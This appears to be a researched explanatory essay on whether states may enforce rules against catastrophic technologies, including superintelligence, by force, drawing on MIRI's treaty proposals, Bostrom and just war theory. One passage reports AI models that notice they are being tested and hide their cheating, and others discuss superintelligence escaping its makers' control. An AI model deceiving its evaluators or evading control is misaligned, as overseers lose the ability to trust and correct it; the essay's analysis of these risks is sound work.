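# Is It Justified to Enforce International Rules Against Catastrophic Technology, by Force if Nothing Else Works?

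## What exactly is being proposed?

A catastrophic technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could kill a large part of humanity, including people far from where it was made. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example. Others are engineered pathogens and superintelligence, an AI system that would be far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks but that nobody has built yet.

Governments have restricted nuclear and biological weapons by treaty for about half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five are recognised as having them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or stockpile biological weapons. Neither treaty gives its members a right to attack a state that breaks it, and neither binds states that have not joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT,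 and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it.

The proposal is that nations, led by the powerful ones, would agree on rules against building catastrophic technologies and hold every state to them, including those that hadn't signed. They would destroy a forbidden project by military force if nothing else would stop it.

### Four separate claims

Four claims make up this proposal, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

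The proposal's first claim is that widely agreed rules may restrict a dangerous technology even for states that would rather build it. Consensus rules are those that most states, including the most powerful, accept and intend to bind everyone. They need not be unanimous, but they require more agreement than the best-known current plan would start with. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes that plan, a draft treaty on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Because two states are not a consensus, however powerful they are, the treaty would at first have a weaker claim on outsiders than the full proposal assumes.

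The rules may also be backed by enforcement, which covers any measure that penalizes or prevents violations, from inspections and sanctions to sabotage and military action. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), the AI theorist and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compares enforcement to taxation. People who refuse to pay taxes face fines, then jail, then guns, but anyone can avoid all of these by paying. He wants international force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" in the same way. He concedes that such force can serve unjust laws as well as just ones. Predictability therefore does not give a body or rule legitimacy, meaning the standing that gives others reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree.

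The proposal allows force only as a last resort, when no other measure has a reasonable prospect of working in the time available. It does not require waiting through ten years of sanctions against a project that will finish in one, but a government that has ten years cannot skip sanctions just because they are slow.

Accepting all of this does not settle whether a particular attack is wise. Force is justified in principle if it is permissible under some realistic set of conditions, whether or not those conditions hold in a given case. *A More Secure World* (United Nations, 2004), a report by a panel of former leaders and officials, drew a similar distinction. It asked the Security Council, the UN body of fifteen states that can authorise force and in which five permanent members each hold a veto, to consider both whether it could lawfully use force and whether it should, "as a matter of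 good conscience and good sense". Someone may believe that force against a secret nuclear weapons programme can be right, and also that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a disaster, since the invaders found no such programme. Similarly, a successful raid somewhere else would not prove that force is justified in principle.

### What the technologies share

Nuclear weapons, pathogens and superintelligent AI belong in one category because the harm they cause could spread across borders and be impossible to undo. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could dim the sunlight and ruin harvests on other continents. A pathogen travels with the people it infects, and nobody can recall it. The fear about superintelligence is that a system smarter than its makers might escape their control and turn on them and everyone else, leaving no chance to try again.

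Yudkowsky argues that who should regulate a product depends on whom it endangers. If it endangers only the customers who knowingly chose it, the decision should be theirs. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can decide. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, it should be regulated by treaty. On this view, a local ban on superintelligence would protect nobody, because a data centre in Iceland would be as dangerous to a Californian as one next door.

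The three technologies differ in how they could cause harm and in how much evidence there is of the danger. A nuclear weapon does harm when someone fires it, and fear of retaliation has so far held most governments back. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory even if the staff mean well. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, even if the builder meant no harm. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and natural epidemics have killed tens of millions, while the case about superintelligence rests on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. The dangers can also overlap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI systems with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue groups to cause a catastrophe.

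A rule also needs a limit that inspectors can check, and for superintelligence that limit has to be well below the point of danger. A 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is accompanied by a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Its *Article II* defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so MIRI proposes to ban any training run (the computation that produces a model) above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. A state could therefore break the rule, perhaps many times, without endangering the world. Yudkowsky defends such a cautious limit by arguing that nobody knows how much further development can go before something irreversible happens.

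### Preemptive and preventive force

Preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force is used against a danger that is neither present nor imminent but that the attacker expects to grow. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives a standard example of each. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War, was preemptive because Israel believed Egypt was about to strike. Israel's raid in 1981 on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, was preventive because Iraq had no bomb and Israel acted before Iraq could acquire one.

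In practice people blur "preemption" and "prevention," often to the benefit of whoever wants to strike. RAND points out that the 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for attacks on terrorists and hostile states even when those targets were not about to attack. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray also criticizes officials and analysts for confusing preemption, which is uncontroversial, with prevention, which is very controversial.

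Proposals for AI also describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive. MIRI writes that states might "act preemptively" against others who try to build superintelligence. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, which would permit sabotage, seizure or military strikes as Protective Actions, also uses the phrase "pre-emptive actions". But an air raid on a half-finished data centre, months or years before anyone could train a dangerous system in it, is preventive by the ordinary definition. The distinction matters because international law gives a threatened state far more room to use force against an imminent attack than against a distant one.

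The usual definitions of preventive force also assume an enemy who means harm, so the United Nations panel wanted evidence of both "capability and specific intent" before anyone used it. That test suits a government assembling warheads to use against a neighbour much better than one building superintelligence in the hope of curing diseases, with no wish to hurt anybody. If the danger is real, it is just as large in the second case, so preventive force should be defined in terms of dangers, with planned attacks as one kind.

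### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The proposal took its current form in March 2023, in Yudkowsky's response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold (the type of chip companies use to train AI) and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved.

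In the passage that made the article famous, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster", governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations". They should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

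Those lines raise almost every hard question about enforcement. An intelligence report, which may be wrong, would trigger an airstrike on a non-party, which never agreed to the rules. The passage mentions no diplomatic steps between the report and the airstrike, so the condition that force be a last resort is at best implied by the word "willing".

Many readers took the article as a call for nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the war that his remedy might start. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answered that a conventional missile would do, that the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons should stand, and that critics had invented quotations about "nuking" data centres. He also added diplomatic steps that the article lacked. In his example, North Korea, with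 around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The great powers should first tell its leaders, plainly and sincerely, that they are frightened and will destroy the site unless it shuts down, and should strike only if that fails. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would reply with nuclear weapons but would accept the risk. His correction about who would use nuclear weapons first is fair, but Vice's worry still applies because the policy knowingly accepts some chance of nuclear war.

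Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* appeals mostly to self-interest, arguing that a government that understood the danger would want the ban for its own sake. It compares this to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but has not used them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a leader might still see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and take the gamble. Against such a state, they write, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required", and the signatories should announce this well beforehand so that nobody miscalculates. If the state fought back, they think even war could be justified.

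This answer implies that force would probably be used against governments that disagree about the facts, because leaders who shared the authors' estimate of the odds would have no reason to build. The coalition's right to bomb people who think it is mistaken would depend heavily on how good its evidence was and who had judged that evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. It is a better precedent for using force than for enforcing international rules, since neither the NPT nor the Security Council had authorised it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf and in Tehran, but those were acts in an ordinary war.

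Others had meanwhile begun turning the idea into legal text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The fullest version so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It sets out the US-Chinese agreement that the 2026 summary condenses. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

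### The range of positions

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI want international rules on AI to be backed by force. A United Nations panel supported the same approach to other dangers in 2004, when it held that the Security Council could authorise preventive force in "nightmare scenarios" that combine terrorists, irresponsible states and weapons of mass destruction. The idea is older than the argument about AI and does not depend on it. Supporters disagree about which states force could be used against. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* objected that attacking countries "whether or not they sign up" goes well beyond an enforceable treaty. This objection does not rule out penalties for states that break their own promises.

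A second camp would enforce the rules through inspections, publicity and sanctions but not force, and would accept that a determined violator may succeed. The world has lived uneasily with that outcome for nuclear weapons since North Korea left the NPT and tested a bomb. It is harder to accept for a technology that might be fatal if built even once, which is why people who see superintelligence that way tend to join the first camp.

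Some people want no such rules, usually because they doubt the danger or fear the harm the rules would do. A review of the book in Lawfare called its central thesis unproven and dependent on three open questions. One reader, commenting under an online copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent and argued that strict controls could cause hundreds of millions of deaths by delaying life-extending medicine. Another replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. The arithmetic is right, but a number that justifies research does not by itself justify airstrikes. Doubts about the danger are also a much weaker objection to rules on nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody disputes.

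The last position is that states may use force without international rules, each judging the danger for itself. The American strategy of 2002 leaned towards this position. So does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. In a passage quoted by a reader under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the scheme, they say that leaders might go on to physically attack data centres if sabotage failed, though they think this "likely unnecessary".

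The destruction of a data centre would look much the same under that scheme as under Yudkowsky's treaty, but the two differ in whether the builders had a published rule they could have obeyed, and whether anyone besides the attacker had agreed that they broke it. The United Nations panel thought this difference decisive. It rejected preventive force by states acting alone, on the ground that "Allowing one to so act is to allow all," but accepted it with collective approval.

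## Why might it be right to stop a state from building something that could kill everyone?

The United Nations panel's demand for collective approval settles who may decide on force. But a coalition could approve an attack unanimously and still be wrong to carry it out, so the proposal also needs a moral argument for stopping a builder who has attacked nobody and may mean well. That argument has five premises:

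1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk of death without their agreement, even if the risk never turns into harm.
2. Some technologies put people everywhere at such a risk, and only a rule that holds everywhere can protect them.
3. A state has no more right than a person to do this to outsiders.
4. The danger is real, and the benefits of the technology do not justify imposing it.
5. Force can take the form of law, so that builders know the rule beforehand and can escape the force by obeying.

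If all five are true, other states may stop the builder, by force if nothing else works. How early they may act is a separate question, which belongs to the ethics of preventive war.

### From customers to the far side of the planet

The argument starts from a familiar idea about harm to others. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent such harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that preventing it always counts in favour of a criminal law. Bowen (2022) explains in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that Mill's principle limits what laws may forbid, while Feinberg's gives a reason to forbid harmful conduct.

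Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* divides products into those that endanger customers, those that endanger bystanders and those that endanger people across the planet. The division depends on whether the victims can avoid the danger. Customers can refuse to buy the product, and bystanders can move to a city with stricter laws. Nobody can move away from a product that endangers people across the planet, so only that kind calls for international rules.

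But danger across a border does not by itself justify force. Carbon dioxide from one country's power stations harms people in others, and hardly anyone would bomb a power station to prevent it. Yudkowsky argues that AI is different because partial efforts against global warming bring partial results. Closing one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the lives, because other researchers would finish the work a little later and everyone would die then.

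One commenter objected that Yudkowsky undervalues delay. Closing a leading laboratory could allow extra months for legislation or safety research, and one country's law can encourage others to follow. That is a fair correction, but the extra months help only if people use them to agree on a wider rule or to make the technology safe.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and technologies can't be uninvented. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

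His main example is the atomic bomb, which turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Science students could then destroy cities, and no government could rid the world of glass and metal.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch their citizens closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something terrible. The world also has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even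 if they suffered greatly for it. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Every state watches its people closely enough to stop them |
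| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | An institution that can hold states to a shared rule |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | An institution that can make every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution from everyone able to go first |

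Superintelligence could belong to type 2a or type 0, and a treaty would help much more if it is type 2a. In that case, leaders know the risk but build because they fear a rival will get there first, and an enforceable rule frees them from the race. In the type 0 case, every government sincerely but wrongly believes that the technology is safe, so they will all agree to go ahead.

Bostrom argues that a general defence needs both preventive policing within states and effective governance above them. Secrecy, careful hiring and limits on materials would each stop only some black balls. He doubts that states could safely wait until they see a danger before building these capacities, because they negotiate slowly and might have only days to act. For type 1 he imagines a camera and microphone around every person's neck, at perhaps $140 per person per year, which raises the fear of world tyranny.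 *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that black balls may exist but rejects worldwide surveillance as the remedy. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on the remedies. As long as building a superintelligence takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, inspectors enforcing a rule against it would have to watch data centres, which are few and large, and people would not need to wear cameras around their necks.

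### Wronging people by risking their lives

Many philosophers would say that people can object to being put at risk of a disaster, even if it is unlikely and never happens. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping victim, who never finds out because the chamber is empty. Smith argues that the player has still violated the victim's rights, and that a third party would have been justified in using even extreme force to prevent it.

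The exact scope of this right is hard to define. If it forbids every risk, it forbids using a toaster, which can start a fire that kills the neighbours. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines this objection, that the right would rule out ordinary life. Counting only risks above a minimum probability could permit too much. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette on another person picks the gun at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is one in 600,000, yet pulling the trigger still seems monstrous.

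Smith's solution is to ask how much explanation the harm would need. If the gun went off, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. A death from making toast would need one, such as faulty wiring and a failed alarm. On this view, people have a right against actions that have their death as a normal outcome, even an improbable one.

That test is useful when nobody can give a trustworthy probability. Yudkowsky believes that developers do not understand the AI systems they train, so losing control of a much smarter one would need no special explanation. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would take a long run of freakish errors would see building superintelligence as more like making toast. The test works less well for a laboratory that keeps a deadly virus behind good seals. An escape would need explaining, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a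 terrible pandemic is a lot to impose on the world. Smith allows that people may also have a right against high probabilities of harm, and judging catastrophic technologies seems to require considering both kinds of risk.

Philosophers also disagree about why putting others at risk is wrong. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, the philosopher John Oberdiek holds that any injury or distress that follows cannot be the reason. Bowen argues that risk is rarely or never a harm in itself. That complicates the usual rule that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it averts, because if the chamber was empty, there was no harm to avert. But someone deciding whether to grab the gun does not know whether the next chamber is loaded, and has to act on the risk.

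Consent could make the risk acceptable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks he is risking. Requiring each person's consent would give everyone on Earth a veto, and would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue.

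It makes sense to demand that a company get the public's consent only when its product poses grave risks. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes AI companies for never asking the public whether it wanted chatbots, but that criticism would apply to any ordinary product, since no company asks the world's permission to sell one.

Even people willing to accept some risk need a common limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

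Enforcers also need the consent of people whom enforcement would endanger. If a coalition attacked a North Korean data centre, North Korea could retaliate against Seoul, whose people would not have agreed to that risk merely because their government opposed superintelligence. A coalition that relies on collective consent should therefore seek agreement beforehand both to the ban and to bombing those who break it.

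### Sovereignty

Bostrom argues that this reasoning applies to governments as well as individuals, so what a state builds at home is not always its own affair. He imagines a pathogen that one malicious person could use to kill billions. A state that refused to monitor for it, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", however well it governed otherwise. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates because it cannot control its territory.

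The reply is convincing but limited. Sovereignty protects a people's right to decide its own affairs, and whether foreigners live or die is not one of them. But Bostrom concludes only that other states would have grounds for complaint, which is much weaker than permission to bomb. Sovereignty also makes it harder for powerful states to find a pretext for attacking weak ones. That protection is worth keeping even when a state has no right to build the technology, and it is a reason not to let a rival be the sole judge of the danger.

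### The benefits given up

A ban on superintelligence would let people die if the technology would have saved them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

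In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for x below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

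These figures count only people who already exist. Under the online version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse that restriction all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation also leaves out what people want. Few people would accept a 95 per cent chance of universal death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission plain, because a surgeon asks the patient first, while a government that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk on everyone's behalf.

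Bostrom's objection is still serious against a permanent ban, because a dying person who would gladly take the gamble on AI would lose their only chance of a cure. But in his fuller models, where AI becomes safer with time, it is often best to wait when the initial risk is high, usually for less than ten years. A ban that ended once builders could show their systems were safe would answer much of his objection, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The objection does not justify building nuclear or biological weapons, which may protect their owners but do not cure disease.

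### When people disagree about the danger

In Smith's example everyone knows that the revolver is loaded, whereas people dispute whether superintelligence poses a danger at all. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed the developments on which the argument for extinction risk depends, from an explosion of machine intelligence to a lethal conflict with human goals. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to fend off regulation, much as tobacco companies once called for more research. Such a motive would not make the companies' warnings false, but it would be a reason to want evidence from people with no financial stake in AI.

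Some of the evidence has changed since El Louadi wrote. Yudkowsky cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser, and models that notice when someone is testing them and hide their cheating. So AI can already do serious damage and sometimes deceives its makers, but this doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

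Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the dispute over rogue AI has led many people to wrongly dismiss the danger of superintelligence. He worries most about the power it would give people, including easier ways to make other dangerous technologies. Someone who finds a machine rebellion implausible could still want a rule against building it for that reason.

Häggström would make developers show that the risk is small before they release a system. The history of nuclear testing supports him, because it shows that experts can be badly wrong about their own device. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists studied whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly judged this very unlikely, but their report still called for further work. In 1954, however, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons,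 and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

This kind of uncertainty can justify refusing someone permission to build. It is a weaker basis for killing people, because a strike is sure to do harm and the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. To justify a strike, a coalition would also need positive evidence of danger that persuades informed people outside the coalition.

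### Force that people can avoid

Someone who accepts the argument so far might ask why only states should act on it. Police have accused a Texas man of firebombing Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in response to such violence.

He distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by the predictability he sees in tax enforcement. People can predict force only when it comes from a few known authorities whose rules they can learn. Vigilantes add to the number of people to fear, and nobody can look up their rules.

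Some commenters accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else. One argued that Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate because the king was breaking norms that Parliament upheld. A reader in Russia described laws so broad that everybody breaks some of them, so the government can punish anyone it likes and call it the rule of law. These replies show that force isn't lawful in Yudkowsky's sense just because a state uses it. Obeying the rule must also keep people safe from that force, and a coalition that bombed a rival for staying just under the published limit on computing power would fail that test.

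Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the company would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. Yudkowsky adds that violent movements lose public sympathy and tend to fail. Commenters questioned the statistics behind that claim, but the point about replacement does not depend on those statistics.

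He says much less about why such violence is wrong, and one commenter described people asking whether he would approve of terrorism that worked. The argument from imposed risk better explains why it is wrong. A third party who disarms the roulette player ends the danger to the sleeper, but someone who firebombs a house leaves the danger from AI unchanged and threatens anyone asleep inside. Even if an attack did delay AI, nobody would know whom the next self-appointed defender might judge to be a threat.

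This reasoning also counts against a state acting alone. A state that bombs one data centre while others keep running, perhaps including its own, has killed people without removing the danger. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports force only to uphold a rule that binds every builder, including the enforcers.

### Which technologies the argument covers

Few technologies satisfy all the premises. The harm must reach people who cannot choose to avoid it, and be too large and permanent for compensation or a second try. The line could be drawn at Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, though the argument does not require that exact number. A single builder must also be able to cause the catastrophe, because otherwise the world could safely tolerate a violator. Finally, people must be able to obey the rule without giving up ordinary life, as they could under a ban on giant unmonitored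 data centres but not under a ban on glass and metal.

The argument best fits a deadly engineered pathogen that spreads easily. It does not fit anthrax, because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. It fits superintelligence if Yudkowsky or Nielsen is right about the danger, but not an ordinary chatbot. Nuclear weapons are an awkward case because nine states already have them, and a tenth with a small arsenal would not by itself doom humanity. The argument for stopping that state depends on what happens as more states follow. The argument does not cover carbon emissions. They may do enormous harm, but no single power station causes it, and a climate treaty can survive a few states cheating while it penalizes them.

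## Can force be just against a danger that has not yet arrived?

Someone who grabs the gun from a Russian roulette player acts while the player's finger is on the trigger. A coalition that bombed a half-built data centre would act months or years before anyone could use it to endanger the world, and might kill people who had harmed nobody and never would. This is the hardest moral objection to the proposal, and it applies even if the danger is real.

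### Why defence usually has to wait

Just war theory is a long tradition about when war is morally permissible. Its main conditions are that a war has a just cause, is a last resort and does harm in proportion to the good, and that soldiers attack only legitimate targets. The usual just cause is defence against aggression, so a war against a state that has attacked nobody seems to fail the first condition. The theologian Francisco de Vitoria held in 1539 that only an injury already done could justify going to war.

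The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) that all defence is against future harm, since nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. It is therefore unclear why an attack should have to be imminent before force against it can be just.

One reason to wait until an attack has begun is that the attack is very good evidence of the attacker's intent. Someone swinging a knife has almost certainly decided to use it, while a hostile neighbour may never do anything. If that is the only reason, other evidence could also justify force. McMahan imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy promises to kill the patient then, and has written the plan in a diary. The police don't believe the story, and no other hospital can keep the patient alive. The attack is days away, yet it is more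 certain than many attacks already under way, and McMahan thinks the patient may strike first. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, similarly argues that preemption differs from prevention in how certain the violation of rights is, not in how soon it will come.

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern just war theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a state may use force before an attack is imminent if the enemy plainly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and is becoming more dangerous the longer the state waits. He meant this test to exclude wars fought only because a rival was growing stronger. Like the United Nations panel's demand for evidence of intent, the test does not cover a well-meaning government whose superintelligence project is dangerous.

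### A licence for every frightened state

Even if a few preventive wars would be just, a rule that allowed them might do more harm than good. The philosopher David Luban makes this argument in *Preventive War* (2004), judging the rule by what would happen if states in general relied on it. Under such a rule, India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other tomorrow. Each would know that the other had the same right, which would be a further reason to strike first. A government that wanted to conquer its neighbour could also claim self-defence.

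Luban rejects a general licence for preventive war but defends a narrower one against what he calls rogue states. He excludes threats whose seriousness does not depend on the target's deliberate acts, because including them would permit too many wars. For example, a country may become more threatening to its neighbours just because its population and economy are growing, and that does not justify attacking it.

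David Rodin, a philosopher of war at Oxford, is less sure about the argument from consequences. Interviewed by Gildea in *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), he said that a rule allowing preventive war sounds destabilising, but that nobody has good evidence about its effects over many decades. He prefers to argue from the rights of the people attacked. Still, there is one well-documented case of a powerful state giving itself this permission.

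### Iraq in 2003

After the attacks of September 2001, the American government feared that Iraq would use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists. In its 2002 strategy, it argued that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing, even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud" (quoted in Daalder, *Beyond Preemption*, 2007). Wachter reports in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* that Vice President Dick Cheney held that even a 1 per cent chance of an attack with such weapons justified striking first.

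Under this reasoning, the worse the imagined harm, the less proof a government needs before it attacks. If a 1 per cent chance is enough, and the estimates are accurate, 99 of every 100 such wars will be against countries that were never going to attack. The reasoning also makes missing evidence easy to explain away. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. But Saddam Hussein's government had deceived inspectors before, so officials who already believed the weapons existed could conclude that it was hiding them well. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles either. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians.

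The public case for war was also available to almost anyone. McMahan reduces it to the claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and made threats. Critics replied that all three were true of the United States, yet no American official would have accepted that Iraq could therefore attack it. A government can answer that its own threats are defensive and its enemy's aggressive, but its enemy will say the same.

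The mistake also made it harder to agree on later cases. Daalder, later the American ambassador to NATO, describes workshops on the use of force with officials and scholars from many regions. Even when participants discussed the dire consequences of an Iranian bomb, they could not agree to use force early to prevent it. He attributes much of this disagreement to the quarrel over Iraq.

### Doyle's four standards

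The political scientist Michael Doyle, a former United Nations official, thinks the traditional limits on striking first are too strict for an age of suicide terrorism and nuclear weapons, and that the Bush administration's limits were much too loose. His book *Striking First* (2008), which shares its title with the RAND study, proposes four standards. The last column of the table below applies them to a superintelligence project in a country that has not joined a treaty against such projects.

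| Standard | Doyle's question | The superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | How many people will die if nobody removes the threat? | Everyone, if the warnings are right |
| Likelihood | How probable is the harm? | Experts disagree widely, and there are no past cases to count |
| Legitimacy | Is the response proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated? | It depends on the means, and on what the coalition has already tried |
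| Legality | Has the threatening state broken the law, and is the response as lawful as possible? | The builder has broken no promise of its own |

Doyle approves of the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, when the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there, but thinks an invasion would have been wrong. So the standards can support one way of stopping a threat and rule out another. He condemns the invasion of Iraq as unnecessary, because sanctions were already keeping Saddam from rebuilding his arsenal. According to Wachter, Doyle also thought an attack on Iran would not meet the standards, given the evidence available when the book came out.

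The standards help most when people agree on the facts, and they give no exact threshold for how likely a harm must be. A review from the Cato Institute quotes Doyle's warning that subjective standards of prevention are "much too likely to be self-serving". Doyle admits that his four standards are not a recipe, but hopes that governments will deliberate better if they have to answer the same questions each time. Having to answer them would have helped in 2003, though a government that had convinced itself about Iraq's weapons could have given answers that fit its belief.

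### People who have done nothing yet

In a reply to Doyle's lectures, McMahan agreed with nearly all of this but thought one condition was missing. Doyle's standards concern the danger and the response, but not what the people who would be attacked have done. McMahan calls people liable to attack if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be attacked, so that attacking them does not wrong them. A murderer with a raised knife is liable, but someone who merely resembles past murderers is not.

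McMahan illustrates the difference with a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. The boy torments animals but has committed no crime. Perhaps society may confine him, as it may quarantine someone with a deadly infection. But confining him would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange.

Most victims of a preventive war are in the boy's position. They are soldiers training on their bases who may know nothing of their leaders' plans. Walzer wrote that such a war would be fought against soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". If the traditional theory is right that only those who pose a threat are legitimate targets, a preventive war has no legitimate targets.

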